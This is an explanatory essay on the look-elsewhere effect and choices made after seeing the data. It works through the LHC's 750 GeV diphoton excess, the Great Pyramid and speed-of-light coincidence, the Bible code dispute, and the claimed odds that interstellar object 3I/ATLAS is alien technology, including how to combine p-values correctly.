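ATLAS's full analysis, *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV* (2016), raised the local significance to 3.9σ, or 1 in 21,000, but the global significance was only 2.1σ, or 1 in 56. The ratio between these probabilities, the trial factor, is about 370, several times larger than in the Higgs search. The team had scanned masses from 200 to 2,000 GeV and let the natural width of the bump vary between 0 and 10% of the mass. The best fit was a bump 45 GeV wide. For a narrow bump, the local significance was only 2.9σ. *Physics at the LHC Run-2 and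 Beyond* (2016) reports that CMS later reached 3.4σ locally and 1.6σ globally by adding data from earlier collisions.

Some theorists thought the agreement between the two experiments made up for the weak global figures. *First interpretation of the 750 GeV di-photon resonance at the LHC* (2015) put the combined global significance above 3σ and called it "strong evidence for new physics". A common argument is that physicists can use a bump in one experiment to decide where to look in the other, so the second needs no correction. Cranmer (2015), in *Testing look-elsewhere effect from combining two searches for the same particle*, warned that this procedure is not fully specified. Nobody had said beforehand which experiment would set the target, how close the second bump had to be, or whether the widths had to agree. The widths did not agree very well, since CMS's data favoured a narrow bump.

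The teams then analysed 2016 data samples four to five times as large as those from 2015, and the excess disappeared. *High mass searches in CMS and ATLAS* (2017) reports that neither experiment found a significant excess. CMS's largest bump was near 620 GeV, with a local significance of 2.4σ to 2.7σ depending on the type of particle assumed. After correction for the look-elsewhere effect, the significance fell below 1σ, according to *Search for high-mass diphoton resonances in proton-proton collisions at 13 TeV* (2016).

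ATLAS's global significances for the two excesses had been almost identical, at 2.2σ for the Higgs boson in February 2012 and 2.1σ at 750 GeV. The correction only estimates how often chance would produce an excess at least as strong, so it was not meant to distinguish between them, but their prior odds were very different. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) notes that most particle physicists would have bet on the Higgs boson long before there was direct evidence for it. No established theory, however, required a particle at 750 GeV.

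### What the correction needs

The correction needs a declared range. CMS's early Higgs excess had a global p-value of about 7% over the full range but about 2% over the narrower one, so anyone free to choose the range afterwards could have made the result look nearly four times stronger. ATLAS and CMS wrote down their procedure in advance to prevent this kind of bias. (A Bayesian analysis imposes a similar penalty by spreading the prior probability over the range.)

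Even a careful choice of which masses to include can be debatable. Earlier experiments had already excluded a Higgs boson below 114.4 GeV with 95% confidence, but Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, prefer to include those masses because most physicists would still have wanted to claim a discovery if a strong signal had appeared there.

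The correction also needs a known background, because an error in the background makes both the local and the global p-values wrong. For one of its two 750 GeV analyses, ATLAS fitted a smooth curve to the data and used simulated background to check how large a false signal the curve could create. Near 750 GeV, the false signal was less than one event.

Physicists also need to know the detector's resolution, which determines how far apart two bumps must be to count as separate. In the ATLAS search, it ranged from about 2 GeV at the lowest masses searched to 13 GeV at the highest.

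Everyday coincidences usually lack a declared search range, a known rate of chance matches and a clear definition of a match. A woman whose friend phones just after she thinks of him has set no range, doesn't know how often such calls happen by chance and hasn't decided how soon after the thought a call must come to count. With a repeated lottery draw, anyone can calculate the chance that two draws match, and an exact match is clearly defined, but nobody said beforehand how many lotteries, or how many years of draws, would count.

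### Five sigma and the searches nobody counts

In practice, physicists do not formally correct for all the searches at a laboratory. *Physics at the LHC Run-2 and Beyond* describes a truly global significance as "hard or impossible to estimate". Grosso and colleagues point out that a graduate student might count only the masses in one analysis, while the head of the laboratory could count every analysis at every experiment. The same 3σ bump might interest the student but be unremarkable to the leader of the whole experiment.

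Some searches cover a large share of the places where a bump could appear. CDF, an experiment at the Tevatron collider near Chicago, scanned 5,036 mass distributions in one general search and corrected for that number by simulating the whole procedure. If each distribution had room for 20 independent bumps, there would be about 100,000 places to look. Chance alone would then produce about 136 bumps of 3σ or more and three of 4σ or more, but the probability of any reaching 5σ would be only 3%.

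Searching in many places is one reason particle physicists by convention require 5σ before they claim a discovery. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) traces the rule to a time when physicists made large numbers of plots and found many supposed particles in them. Rough estimates of the number of trials led to the advice to "wait for nearly 5σ effects". The margin above 3σ is meant to allow for searches that nobody has counted. The threshold normally applies to the local significance, so CMS could announce the Higgs boson at 5.0σ although its global significance was lower.

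Smaller excesses still appear regularly. In *Search for a narrow resonance* (2026), CMS reports one at 13.6 GeV with a local significance of 3.5σ and a global significance, estimated using simulations, of 1.9σ.

The 5σ rule also helps because physicists may underestimate errors in their equipment or background model, as Lyons (2013) notes in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*. If such errors dominate and are twice as large as the team thinks, a 5σ result is only a 2.5σ result, and the p-value is about 20,000 times larger. He also thinks a single threshold is too blunt. An experiment that measures one quantity has almost no look-elsewhere effect, and it makes little sense to penalise it because other experiments search widely. To provoke discussion, he proposed thresholds that depend on how surprising the claim is and how widely people searched. He suggested 3σ for a way of producing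 top quarks that the Standard Model already predicted, 7σ for the many hypothetical particles of supersymmetry, and more than 8σ for neutrinos that travel faster than light.

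## Deciding what counts as a match after seeing it

Physicists can correct for a search because they decide beforehand which masses to scan and what counts as a bump. People who find coincidences usually choose what to compare and what counts as a match after seeing the data. If a monument's latitude resembles a famous number, they count it as a match, but they might equally have accepted its height or longitude. Gelman and Loken call this problem "forking paths" when it occurs in research.

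### One test run, many possible

Gelman and Loken distinguish four ways of testing a hypothesis:

| What the researcher does | Can readers take the p-value at face value? |
|---|---|
| Runs the only test planned | Yes |
| Chooses one of several possible tests before seeing the data | Yes |
| Looks at the data, then runs one test that suits them | No |
| Runs many tests and reports the best | No |

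They think the researchers they criticise, including Beall and Tracy, looked at the data and then ran one test that suited them.

One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a researcher who expects Democrats to do better on a mathematics test about health care and Republicans to do better on one about the military. If the pattern appears only among men, she can say that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, she can say that women are more sensitive to context. Suppose there is no real effect, and she tests only the men because they show the larger difference. She would have tested only the women if their difference had been larger. If the two groups are similar in size, she gets a "significant" result whenever either group would have given one. This happens about 10% of the time (1 − 0.95²), the same false positive rate as if she had tested both groups.

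Because of this risk, the psychologists Brian Nosek, Jeffrey Spies and Matt Motyl checked one of their own findings before publishing it. They had found that political extremism was associated with seeing images as black or white rather than as shades of grey. *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (American Scientist, 2014) recounts that they repeated the experiment with a large new sample and an analysis fixed in advance. Their first estimate implied a 99% chance of another significant result, but the new p-value was 0.59.

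An ancient monument has only one latitude, which anyone can look up, so a researcher cannot fix the analysis in advance and collect new data as a psychologist can. The researcher can instead list the other matches that people would have accepted.

### The Great Pyramid and the speed of light

Light travels at 299,792,458 metres per second in a vacuum, and latitude 29.9792458° N crosses the Great Pyramid of Giza. In *The Great Pyramid of Giza and the Speed of Light*, Cook checked this claim after seeing it on the social network X and found it exactly true. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, also rated it true but did not think the match meant anything.

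The obvious objection is that the metre did not exist until more than four thousand years after the Egyptians built the pyramid. In 2016 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander pointed out on his blog, Slate Star Codex, that believers can reply that aliens could have defined the metre as French scientists later did, as a ten-millionth of the distance from the equator to the North Pole. He therefore set the objection aside and tried to count the matches that would have been equally impressive.

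Alexander first asked how many of the digits matter. The seventh decimal place of a latitude is about a centimetre on the ground, and the pyramid is about 230 metres wide. According to Full Fact, around 20,000 latitudes with seven decimal places cross it. Alexander dropped the last three digits, since 29.9792° is closer to the pyramid's centre than the full number. That left six matching digits, and he put the chance of matching them at one in a million.

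He then looked for other ways to get a match. The pyramid's longitude, 31.134° E, resembles nothing in particular, but a match there would have counted. So would a latitude of 10.7925° N, because light travels at about 1,079,250,000 kilometres per hour. Each new choice multiplies the number of possible matches:

| Choice | Options | Possible matches so far |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude or longitude | 2 | 2 |
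| Metres per second, kilometres per hour, cubits per second or cubits per hour | 4 | 8 |
| Great Pyramid or Sphinx | 2 | 16 |
| 90 or 100 degrees between the equator and the pole | 2 | 32 |
| 29.9792 or 2.99792, north or south | 4 | 128 |
| Position, height or width | 3 | 384 |
| Giza or Stonehenge | 2 | 768 |
| Speed of light or one of three other constants | 4 | 3,072 |

Alexander was fairly confident of the first 128 alternatives, which raise the chance of a match from one in a million to about 1 in 8,000. He found the other choices harder to judge, but including them gives 3,072 alternatives and a chance of about 1 in 300. He had tried to be fair to the believers by leaving out feet and miles, the two smaller pyramids at Giza and less famous ancient sites. But he had run out of objections, and 1 in 300 was still an impressive coincidence. He concluded that he was probably not creative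 enough to find all the alternatives, and that he should be slow to rule out similar gaps when he reads real studies.

Part of the remainder comes from his starting figure. One in a million is the chance that six random digits match six given ones, but the pyramid covers about 20 different latitudes with four decimal places, and any of them could have been the match. A line from pole to pole is about 20,000 km long, so a building 230 metres wide placed at random along it has about a 1 in 87,000 chance of covering a given latitude. With 3,072 opportunities, the chance of at least one match is about 1 in 28. Alexander's own list therefore accounts for most of what he thought was left over.

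The 3.5% estimate is rough, and should be lower for two reasons. Alexander admitted that the last few choices do not simply multiply, because a height has no northern or southern version. Some matches are also less likely than others. The Sphinx measures only about 20 metres from north to south, so a given line of latitude is less than a tenth as likely to cross it as to cross the pyramid.

The Egyptians would also have built in Egypt, which is roughly 1,000 km from north to south. A pyramid placed at random within Egypt has about a 1 in 4,300 chance of covering a given latitude there, twenty times the chance for one placed at random between the poles. But limiting the site to Egypt also rules out many of the alternatives, because they would put the pyramid in places such as Uganda or Tanzania.

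### How long the list may be

Alexander's list included only the kind of match that believers had already found, between a famous constant and a measurement of a monument. He thought of other matches that would have caused just as much excitement. A latitude of exactly 30° would have put the pyramid a third of the way from the equator to the pole. A latitude of 19.69724° could have stood for the date of the first Moon landing. (The astronauts landed on 20 July 1969 and returned to Earth on 24 July, but the date of their return would probably have been close enough.) Stones in four colours, always paired in the same way, might have represented DNA. He asked whether it was fair to count all of these and could not give a confident yes.

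*The Math of Suspicious Coincidences*, an essay written partly in response to Alexander, counts differently. It supposes 50 prominent places and 25 well-known constants. Moving the decimal point and switching between north, south, east and west turns the constants into about 200 lines on the map, which gives 10,000 possible matches between a place and a line. If each match has a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is 9.5%. The essay adds that this is only one category of coincidence and that a person could easily think of ten. If each had a 9.5% chance of producing a match, the chance of at least one match would be 63%.

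So the same coincidence has a probability of 3.5%, 9.5% or 63%, depending on the list. Believers have little reason to make the list long, but sceptics are tempted to. A sceptic who keeps adding alternatives until the coincidence looks ordinary is also choosing an analysis after seeing the result.

It is reasonable to count an alternative match if the people who spread the claim would have spread that one too. They would have spread a match between the pyramid's height and the digits of the speed of light, since it would have suited the same story about aliens, but not a match with the width of a car park in Cairo. Many cases are less clear, so it is more honest to give a range for the probability of a chance match. Even a small probability would support the story about aliens only if aliens were likely to mark their work in this way.

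Some coincidences have few equally good alternatives. In the essay's hypothetical example, a coordinate of Isaac Newton's birthplace matches the gravitational constant to five figures. Newton is the person most closely associated with gravity, and few other numbers matter as much to it, so perhaps a few dozen other matches would have been as good. A sceptic could not fairly count every pairing of a scientist with a constant as an alternative. By contrast, nothing connected the Great Pyramid with light before someone noticed the matching digits.

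### Hidden words in Genesis

The pyramid calculation depends on imagining what believers would have accepted as a match. The Bible code is the claim that the Hebrew text of Genesis contains hidden references to later events, and its critics could directly measure how much freedom there was in choosing what counted as a match.

The claim concerns equidistant letter sequences, words spelled by evenly spaced letters. Every second letter of "coast", for example, spells "cat". People who look for codes ignore the spaces between words, allow any distance between the letters and read backwards as well as forwards. A text of L letters then contains about L²/(k − 1) evenly spaced sequences of k letters. Genesis has 78,064 letters, so it contains about 1.5 billion such sequences of five letters. If all 22 letters of the Hebrew alphabet were equally common, any given five-letter word would appear among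 them about 300 times by chance.

Michael Drosnin's best-seller *The Bible Code* (1997) presented groups of such words as predictions. He told Newsweek that he would believe his critics when they found a message about the assassination of a prime minister in *Moby Dick*. McKay (1997) found one about Indira Gandhi and published it in *Assassinations Foretold in Moby Dick!*, along with messages about the killings of Abraham Lincoln, Leon Trotsky, Martin Luther King, John F. Kennedy and Yitzhak Rabin. He found them even though English is much less flexible than Hebrew for this purpose, because its vowels are written. Some readers thought he was serious, so he added a note explaining that the patterns were pure chance, and that they look amazing because people underestimate how many things there are to look for and how many places to look.

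This is a good answer to Drosnin, who had no rules about which words to search for, but not to the scientific paper behind his book. In *Equidistant Letter Sequences in the Book of Genesis*, Witztum, Rips and Rosenberg (1994) accepted that some related words will appear near each other in any text, and set out to show that this happens in Genesis more often than expected by chance.

They tested whether the names of famous rabbis, who lived long after anyone wrote Genesis, lay unusually close to the dates of their birth or death. Hebrew dates can use letters instead of numerals, so the dates are words too. The team began with 34 rabbis who had long entries in an encyclopedia. To avoid any appearance of having fitted the test to the data, they later drew up a fresh list of 32 rabbis with shorter entries and published a significance test for that list only. The test had these steps:

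1. They wrote the text in a spiral around an imaginary cylinder, so that letters far apart in the text could be neighbours on its surface.
2. For each name and date, they measured how close together the two words lay. They then repeated the measurement for up to 124 slightly uneven versions, in which each of the last three gaps between letters could be up to two places longer or shorter. If the evenly spaced words were closer than nearly all the uneven ones, the pair got a low score.
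3. They combined the scores of all the pairs with two different formulas, once with names of the form "Rabbi Abraham" and once without. This gave four overall results.
4. They matched the rabbis with one another's dates at random, 999,999 times, and counted how many of these arrangements did better than the correct one.

On the best of the four measures, the correct arrangement ranked fourth in a million. Witztum and his colleagues multiplied 0.000004 by four because they had used four measures, and reported a p-value of 0.000016, or about 1 in 60,000. They ran the same test on the Book of Isaiah, on part of a Hebrew translation of *War and Peace* and on four scrambled versions of Genesis, and none gave a significant result.

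The journal *Statistical Science* published the paper as a "challenging puzzle" after its referees failed to find the error. The Institute of Mathematical Statistics (1999) later explained that the editors had not meant publication as scientific approval.

Multiplying by four properly corrected for having four measures. But the team had also chosen which names, spellings and dates to use, and the p-value didn't account for those choices.

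### How much freedom the names allowed

McKay, Bar-Natan and colleagues (1999), in *Solving the Bible Code Puzzle*, compared choosing names for the rabbis to listing the names of President Kennedy. He was called John F. Kennedy, Jack Kennedy, JFK, Mr. President and, on one occasion, "the man who accompanied Jackie to Paris". Rabbis have at least as many names, including nicknames and acronyms, often with several spellings. Witztum and his colleagues used fewer than half of the available names.

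Twenty names that a compiler could reasonably include or leave out make 2^20, or about a million, possible lists. Many of these are nearly identical, so they do not amount to a million independent tries. But a compiler would not need to try them all, and could instead check each name separately and keep the ones that help.

The result depended heavily on a few names. One of the 102 names on the new list strengthened it by a factor of ten, and removing the five most influential names weakened it by a factor of 860. Removing the four rabbis who contributed most raised the p-value from 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 30.

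To show that this freedom was enough to produce such a result, Bar-Natan and McKay made a list of names for the same rabbis that would succeed in *War and Peace*. They kept 83 of the original names, deleted 20 and added 29, often just replacing one accepted spelling with another. The new list gave a one-in-a-million result in the opening of the Hebrew translation, and nothing interesting in Genesis. Witztum and his colleagues had used the same passage of *War and Peace* as a control and found nothing there. Menachem Cohen, a Bible scholar at Bar-Ilan University, found "no essential difference" in quality between the lists, and a rabbi who looked at both called them "equally appalling".

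This shows that someone could have produced the 1994 result by choosing names, but not that anyone did. For evidence of that, McKay and colleagues turned to decisions that should not have mattered, such as how to write the dates. Witztum and his colleagues had used three forms, roughly equivalent to "May 1st", "on May 1st" and "1st of May". Hebrew has at least five more. The table shows the best of the four results for each form used alone, as the fraction of random arrangements that did at least as well:

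| Date form | Used in 1994? | First list, 34 rabbis | Fresh list, 32 rabbis |
|---|---|---|---|
| "May 1st" | Yes | 0.17 | 0.00002 |
| "on May 1st" | Yes | 0.00001 | 0.009 |
| "1st of May" | Yes | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| "on 1st of May" | No | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Four others | No | 0.28 to 0.71 | 0.05 to 0.62 |

Each of the three forms the team used did well on at least one list, and none of the others did. McKay and colleagues tried all 255 possible combinations of the eight forms on four measures of success. The combination from 1994 came first on two measures, third on another and sixth on the last. They warned against turning these rankings into a probability, because some forms are more common than others.

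They made many other small changes, for example to the formula for the distance between two words. Statisticians call this a sensitivity analysis, and *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem* (Rubin, 2017) assesses it as one remedy for forking paths. If the code were real, arbitrary changes ought to strengthen the result about as often as they weaken it, but nearly all the changes weakened it. None of 67 changes to the distance formula improved the outcome of the random-matching test for either list.

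Nobody would have had to try all these formulas to pick the best. If someone chooses names because they do well under one formula, the same names will tend to do worse under others. A lucky result would show the same pattern, since a score that is extreme by chance usually becomes less extreme when the details change. The variations are therefore evidence against a real code. They do not, on their own, show whether the result came from selection or luck, although the reported odds against luck were 60,000 to 1.

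McKay and colleagues also thought the results for the two lists of rabbis were suspiciously similar. In the original team's early calculations, the overall scores differed by a factor of only 1.12. When McKay and colleagues divided the same rabbis into two groups at random, the scores typically differed by a factor of about 700, and fewer than one division in a hundred gave such a close match. But they had noticed the similarity before calculating its probability, so they were careful not to conclude too much from it.

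The choice of text also helped the result. The 1994 paper used the Koren edition of Genesis, and six other editions, which differed from it by 3 to 43 letters, all gave weaker results. Deleting ten letters at random weakened the result for the fresh list by an average factor of 4,000, because one missing letter destroys every sequence that spans it. This is a serious problem for anyone who believes the code dates from the original text, because scholars think the spelling changed a great deal before the earliest surviving copies.

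### Who chose the names

In *A Refutation Refuted*, a reply to an early version of the *War and Peace* experiment, Witztum objected that Bar-Natan and McKay had spent months searching for names that worked and had broken the rules to include them. He wrote that the names in the Genesis experiment came from Shlomo Zalman Havlin, a professor of bibliography at Bar-Ilan, who did not know which ones would succeed. If so, it would not matter whether Havlin's rules were arbitrary, or even whether he had any.

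Witztum is right that an arbitrary choice does no harm if the person making it cannot know how it will affect the result. Bar-Natan and McKay had admittedly tuned their list, so the comparison between the two experiments depends on whether Havlin chose blindly.

The surviving documents do not settle this. Rips said in a lecture in about 1985 that "we took every possible variant that we considered reasonable", and did not mention Havlin. In its papers of 1986 and 1987, the team thanked Havlin only for advice. McKay and colleagues found no clear statement from before about 1992 that he had prepared the lists. In 1996 Havlin certified that he had prepared them on his own. He described his rules, admitted some mistakes and said he might decide a few cases differently if he did it again. By then the lists were about ten years old, and it was hard to tell whether the rules had guided the choices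 or explained them afterwards.

Witztum also argued that anyone rigging the experiment would have included some of the names Havlin left out. Havlin's account identified names he had omitted by mistake or for reasons he could no longer remember. Seven of them were the right length and appeared in Genesis as equidistant sequences, and adding them to the fresh list made one of the overall scores 20 times stronger.

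This is evidence that nobody had picked the available names to get the strongest possible result. It is weaker evidence that the choice was blind, because someone who stopped once the result looked impressive would also have missed some helpful names. There is a similar argument about the date forms. Witztum says that adding "on 1st of May" would have improved his team's result. According to McKay and colleagues' figures, it would have improved one of the raw scores for the fresh list but made the random-matching result 16 times weaker.

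A better test is to have someone else choose the names. McKay and colleagues asked Simcha Emanuel, a historian of rabbinical literature at Tel Aviv University, to list names for the same 32 rabbis without looking at the original lists. About 23% of random arrangements then did at least as well as the correct one on the most favourable of the four measures. For 26 rabbis whom nobody had used before, 40% did.

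In a closer imitation of the original experiment, Emanuel saw the names and spelling rules for the first list and applied them to a corrected version of the fresh one. The p-value was 0.25. McKay and colleagues then pointed out some remaining differences in style, and he revised his list. This lowered the p-value to 0.066 after correction for the four measures, the closest any of these experiments came to success. McKay and colleagues acknowledged that their comments had made the revised list less independent.

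Witztum disputed these experiments too, alleging that the critics had changed Emanuel's data without his knowledge. *Replication of the famous rabbis experiment* replies that the critics used the data exactly as Emanuel provided them, and accuses Witztum of trying to influence Emanuel's choices. Witztum also insisted that an expert in rabbinical bibliography had to approve any rival list, according to *Concerning Witztum's response to our article*, and he did not accept Cohen as one.

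Witztum (2020), in *סיגנל של מערכת צפני ELS* ("The signal of a system of ELS codes"), proposed a test that avoids arguments over individual names. He reasoned that if someone has fitted a list to one stretch of text, adding more text should weaken the result, because the new letters contribute only noise. When he doubled the length of the passage from *War and Peace*, the critics' result weakened by a factor of about 1,000. When he extended Genesis to the same length with the text that follows it in the Bible, his own result became about 2,300 times stronger. He scrambled the added text many times, and fewer than one version in 1,000 gave such a large increase.

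However, he found that increase on only one of his two measures. On the other, which had produced the famous result in 1994, the signal fell to about a fifth of its former strength. Witztum took the larger of the two changes and did the same for the scrambled texts, so his p-value accounts for that choice, but not for other ways he could have designed the test, such as adding a different amount of text or scrambling it differently. He also reused names that people had been arguing about for decades, so the test cannot replace an experiment with new names chosen by someone who does not know which ones will work.

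## Multiplying the odds of selected oddities

The Bible code dispute was about a single statistical result. In other cases, people assign odds to each of several coincidences involving one object and multiply them together. A recent example is the suggestion that the comet 3I/ATLAS might be alien technology.

A telescope in Chile discovered 3I/ATLAS on 1 July 2025. It was only the third object from outside the solar system that astronomers had seen passing through, after 1I/'Oumuamua in 2017 and 2I/Borisov in 2019. Later that month Hibberd, Crowl and Loeb (2025), in *Is the Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS Alien Technology?*, listed nine considerations in favour of a technological origin. Avi Loeb, the best known of the three, is an astrophysicist at Harvard. They called the paper "largely a pedagogical exercise" and said they did not necessarily believe the hypothesis. Three of the nine items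 came with a percentage:

| Oddity | Probability by chance |
|---|---|
| The comet's orbit is within 5° of the plane of Earth's orbit, but it travels in the opposite direction to the planets | 0.2% |
| It passes unusually close to Venus, Mars and Jupiter | 0.005% |
| The Sun hides it from Earth when it is closest to the Sun | 7% |

The table has no combined figure for all three, although the 0.005% is a product of separate figures for the three planets. In November, Loeb combined a probability of less than 0.0005% for the comet's size with the 0.2% for its orbit to get one in a hundred million, according to IBTimes UK's *Avi Loeb Calculates 3I/ATLAS is One in 100 Million Chance*.

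Loeb's list of anomalies had eight items on 29 October and eventually reached 18, according to IBTimes UK's *3I/ATLAS Shock* and *What If 3I/ATLAS Is AI/ATLAS?*, respectively. IBTimes UK's *3I/ATLAS Update* gives one version of the list, along with the rule that the probability of several independent anomalies is the product of their individual probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of the first six items gives odds of 1 in 250 billion billion. Loeb did not publish that number, but he told The Debrief that if you combine all the anomalies, the probability that the object belongs with known comets is "extremely small".

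### Why a product of p-values is not a p-value

Multiplying the three percentages in the July table gives 7 in a billion. If the three are independent, this is the probability that an ordinary comet would be at least as odd as 3I/ATLAS in all three ways. But a comet could be just as odd overall without matching it in every way. For example, it might pass a little further from the planets but have an orbit even closer to their plane. A p-value has to include those comets too.

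The product also shrinks with every feature added, however ordinary. Ten average features, each with a p-value of 0.5, give a product of 1 in 1,024.

The statistician Ronald Fisher found the correct way to use the product, which *E-values* (2019) describes. Let w be the product of K independent p-values, and let L be −ln w. The probability that chance alone gives a product of w or less is:

combined p-value = w × (1 + L + L²/2! + … + L^(K−1)/(K−1)!)

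Statisticians usually express this by saying that −2 ln w follows a chi-squared distribution with 2K degrees of freedom.

The case of two p-values shows where the extra terms come from. The two values are the coordinates of a point in a square with sides of length 1. By chance alone, the point is equally likely to fall anywhere in the square. The points at least as low as the observed one on both scales fill a rectangle of area w. The points whose coordinates multiply to w or less fill a larger region under a curve, with an area of w × (1 + L). If both p-values are 0.5, the rectangle covers 25% of the square and the region under the curve covers 60%. For the object with ten average features, the formula gives a combined p-value of 84%.

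For the comet, L is 18.8 and the sum in brackets is 196, so the combined p-value is about 1.4 in a million. That is still very small, but about 200 times larger than the product.

*Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (2017) compares several methods, including Fisher's. Tippett's method uses only the smallest p-value and corrects for the number of tests. Here it gives 1 − (1 − 0.00005)³, or 0.015%, which is more than 100 times Fisher's figure. Both methods are valid if the researcher chooses between them in advance.

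### Picking the oddest features

Fisher's formula for combining p-values assumes that none have been left out. Someone who examines an object and lists only its oddities violates this assumption by leaving out the ordinary features.

Suppose that astronomers measure 100 independent features of an ordinary comet. The p-values will be spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so the five smallest will typically be near 1/101, 2/101, 3/101, 4/101 and 5/101. Their product is about 1 in 88 million. Fisher's formula for combining five p-values converts this product to a p-value of about 1 in 15,000, which is still far too small for an ordinary comet.

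A proper test compares the five smallest p-values with the five smallest that chance would produce. The rank truncated product method, which *Too Many, Too Improbable* (2021) describes, does this for any number of p-values fixed in advance. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) gives a version of Fisher's test for the same problem. This version uses the fact that, if only chance is at work, the five smallest p-values are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and the sixth smallest. Dividing each of them by the sixth, 6/101, gives 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6. Fisher's formula then gives a combined p-value of 0.60, which correctly provides no evidence that the comet is unusual.

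Nobody knows how many features of 3I/ATLAS could have ended up on Loeb's list. A comet has a speed, a colour, a rotation period, a direction of arrival and a ratio between each pair of gases in its plume. Opposite findings could both count as oddities. In July, Hibberd and colleagues listed the lack of any sign of escaping gas as evidence for technology. After astronomers detected gas, Loeb's list included the unusual amount of nickel in it.

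However, selection does not fully explain the published percentages. If they were the lowest three of 100 independent p-values, their product would be as small as 7 in a billion only about 2% of the time by chance. So it is worth checking whether the oddities are independent and the percentages are right.

### Oddities that depend on each other

Probabilities can be multiplied safely if each one takes the earlier ones into account. Hibberd and colleagues did this for the planets by keeping the comet's orbit fixed and varying only its arrival date. But they do not seem to have done it for the comet's position behind the Sun. They counted the comet as hidden if it appeared within 30° of the Sun, and their 7% probability is about the fraction of the whole sky within that distance.

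An object that orbits almost in Earth's plane stays in a narrow band of the sky that also contains the Sun. At its closest approach to the Sun, 3I/ATLAS was 1.36 times as far from it as Earth is. An object at that distance and in that plane appears within 30° of the Sun about 29% of the time. Once the orbit is on the list of oddities, it is therefore hardly odd that the object was hidden near the Sun at its closest approach.

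The longer list has clearer cases. One item is a jet of material pointing towards the Sun, with a probability below 1 in 1,000. Another is that the comet's axis of rotation points almost at the Sun. Loeb put the odds of that at 1 in 40,000, according to IBTimes UK's *The Odds Are 1 in 40,000*. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 40 million. But *The Anti-Tail of 3I/ATLAS Wobbled Before Perihelion* (Loeb, 2025) explains that the astronomers who mapped the jet worked out the direction of the axis from the jet's average direction. If the jet comes from near the pole that faces the Sun, the two items are largely the same fact, and the probability of both is closer to 1 in 40,000.

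Loeb's calculation also includes the comet's approach to Jupiter twice. The comet's distance from Jupiter almost exactly matched the planet's Hill radius, the distance within which its gravity can hold on to a satellite, and Loeb gave this match a probability of 0.00004. His figure of 0.00005 for the comet's arrival time already includes the approach to Jupiter, and would be about 45 times larger without it.

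### Recalculating the orbital figures

Hibberd and colleagues calculated the 0.2% for the orbit correctly, but they counted only backward orbits. An orbit's orientation can be represented by an arrow at right angles to it, pointing up if the object travels the same way as the planets and down if it travels the other way. If orbits are oriented at random, the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction, and the chance that it points within 5° of straight down is 0.19%. A forward orbit in the same plane would have been just as well aligned with the planets, and counting forward orbits too doubles the figure to about 0.4%.

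Hibberd and colleagues treated backward orbits as special because such orbits make the object very hard for humans to intercept. Steven Novella, in *Avi Loeb and the Alien Technology Hypothesis* (2025), asked whether anyone had thought of this reason before seeing the orbit, and whether Loeb could have found an equally good motive for a different one. A forward orbit would surely have been easy to explain, since it makes the planets easier to visit. Novella's own figure of 2.7% is wrong because he divided a range of 10° by the 360° in a circle. Orbits can tilt in any direction, so the calculation has to use areas on a sphere.

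The figure for the planets needs a bigger correction. Hibberd and colleagues calculated how often each planet would be at least as close to the comet's position as it actually was, and got 5.53% for Venus, 3.97% for Mars and 2.20% for Jupiter. Multiplying these gives 0.005%, but Fisher's formula gives 0.29%.

Novella also asked why the aliens would choose those three planets rather than, say, Mercury, Earth and Saturn. He called the argument a lottery fallacy because other combinations would have served equally well. There are 35 ways to choose three planets from the seven other than Earth. If the planets' positions are independent, there is about a 3% chance that the best three will do at least as well as Venus, Mars and Jupiter did.

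The standard for a close pass was also generous. The comet's distance from Venus was 0.65 times the distance between Earth and the Sun, or nearly 100 million km. Hibberd and colleagues even wrote that it had passed "close to Pluto" at about eight times that distance.

| Oddity | Published | Recalculated | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbit near the plane of the planets | 0.2% | 0.4% | Forward orbits count too |
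| Passes close to three planets | 0.005% | 3% | Fisher's formula, and any three of seven planets |
| Hidden behind the Sun | 7% | 29% | The orbit is already known to lie near Earth's plane |

Fisher's formula combines the new figures into a p-value of about 0.2%, over a thousand times larger than the 1.4 in a million from the original figures. If these were the lowest three figures among only 20 features of the comet's path that people might have found odd, a combined p-value at least this low would occur by chance about 18% of the time. The number 20 is a guess, but it does not seem too high for a path that involves eight planets, the Sun, a speed, a direction and several dates.

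### The other anomalies

This calculation covers only the comet's path, and many of the later anomalies concern its size, jets and chemistry. Jason Wright, a Penn State astronomer who directs a centre for research on extraterrestrial intelligence, answered ten of the claimed anomalies in November 2025. Starlust's *Penn State astronomer rebuts Avi Loeb’s claims of 10 'anomalies' in 3I/ATLAS* summarises his replies. He thought the odds for the orbit and arrival time were miscalculated, and that the mass estimate was incorrect because the measurements were too imprecise. Astronomers have understood for decades how jets can point towards the Sun.

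Wright accepted that some features were notable, including the ratio of nickel to iron, the low water content and the rapid brightening, but he thought they were consistent with the known chemistry and physics of comets. Astronomers have also seen so few interstellar comets that it is difficult to say how unusual a feature is among them. Most of the probabilities come from comparing 3I/ATLAS with comets that formed around the Sun, and a comet from another star could easily have a different composition.

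The probability assigned to the object's size depends heavily on assumptions. Loeb argued that interstellar space does not contain enough rock for such a large object to turn up so soon. For a diameter above 10 km, he gave a probability of less than 0.1% under one assumption about how the rock is divided between large and small objects, and less than 0.0005% under another. The one-in-a-hundred-million figure uses the second assumption and would have been one in 500,000 with the first.

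The comet may not be that large in any case. According to National Geographic, observations with the Hubble Space Telescope and other data suggest that its solid core is at most 3.5 miles (5.6 km) long and might be only 1,450 feet (440 m) across. Loeb himself had noted in his *Comment on "Discovery and Preliminary Characterization of a Third Interstellar Object"* (2025) that the problem would disappear if the object were a comet with a core smaller than 0.6 km.

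### Loeb's defence

Loeb and his co-authors said they published because the consequences could be dire if the hypothesis were true, and because it was interesting and fun to pursue whether or not it was likely. In a blog post that Novella quotes, Loeb wrote that a natural origin was by far the most likely, but that the paper's ideas could apply to the tens of interstellar objects that the Vera C. Rubin Observatory should find over the next decade.

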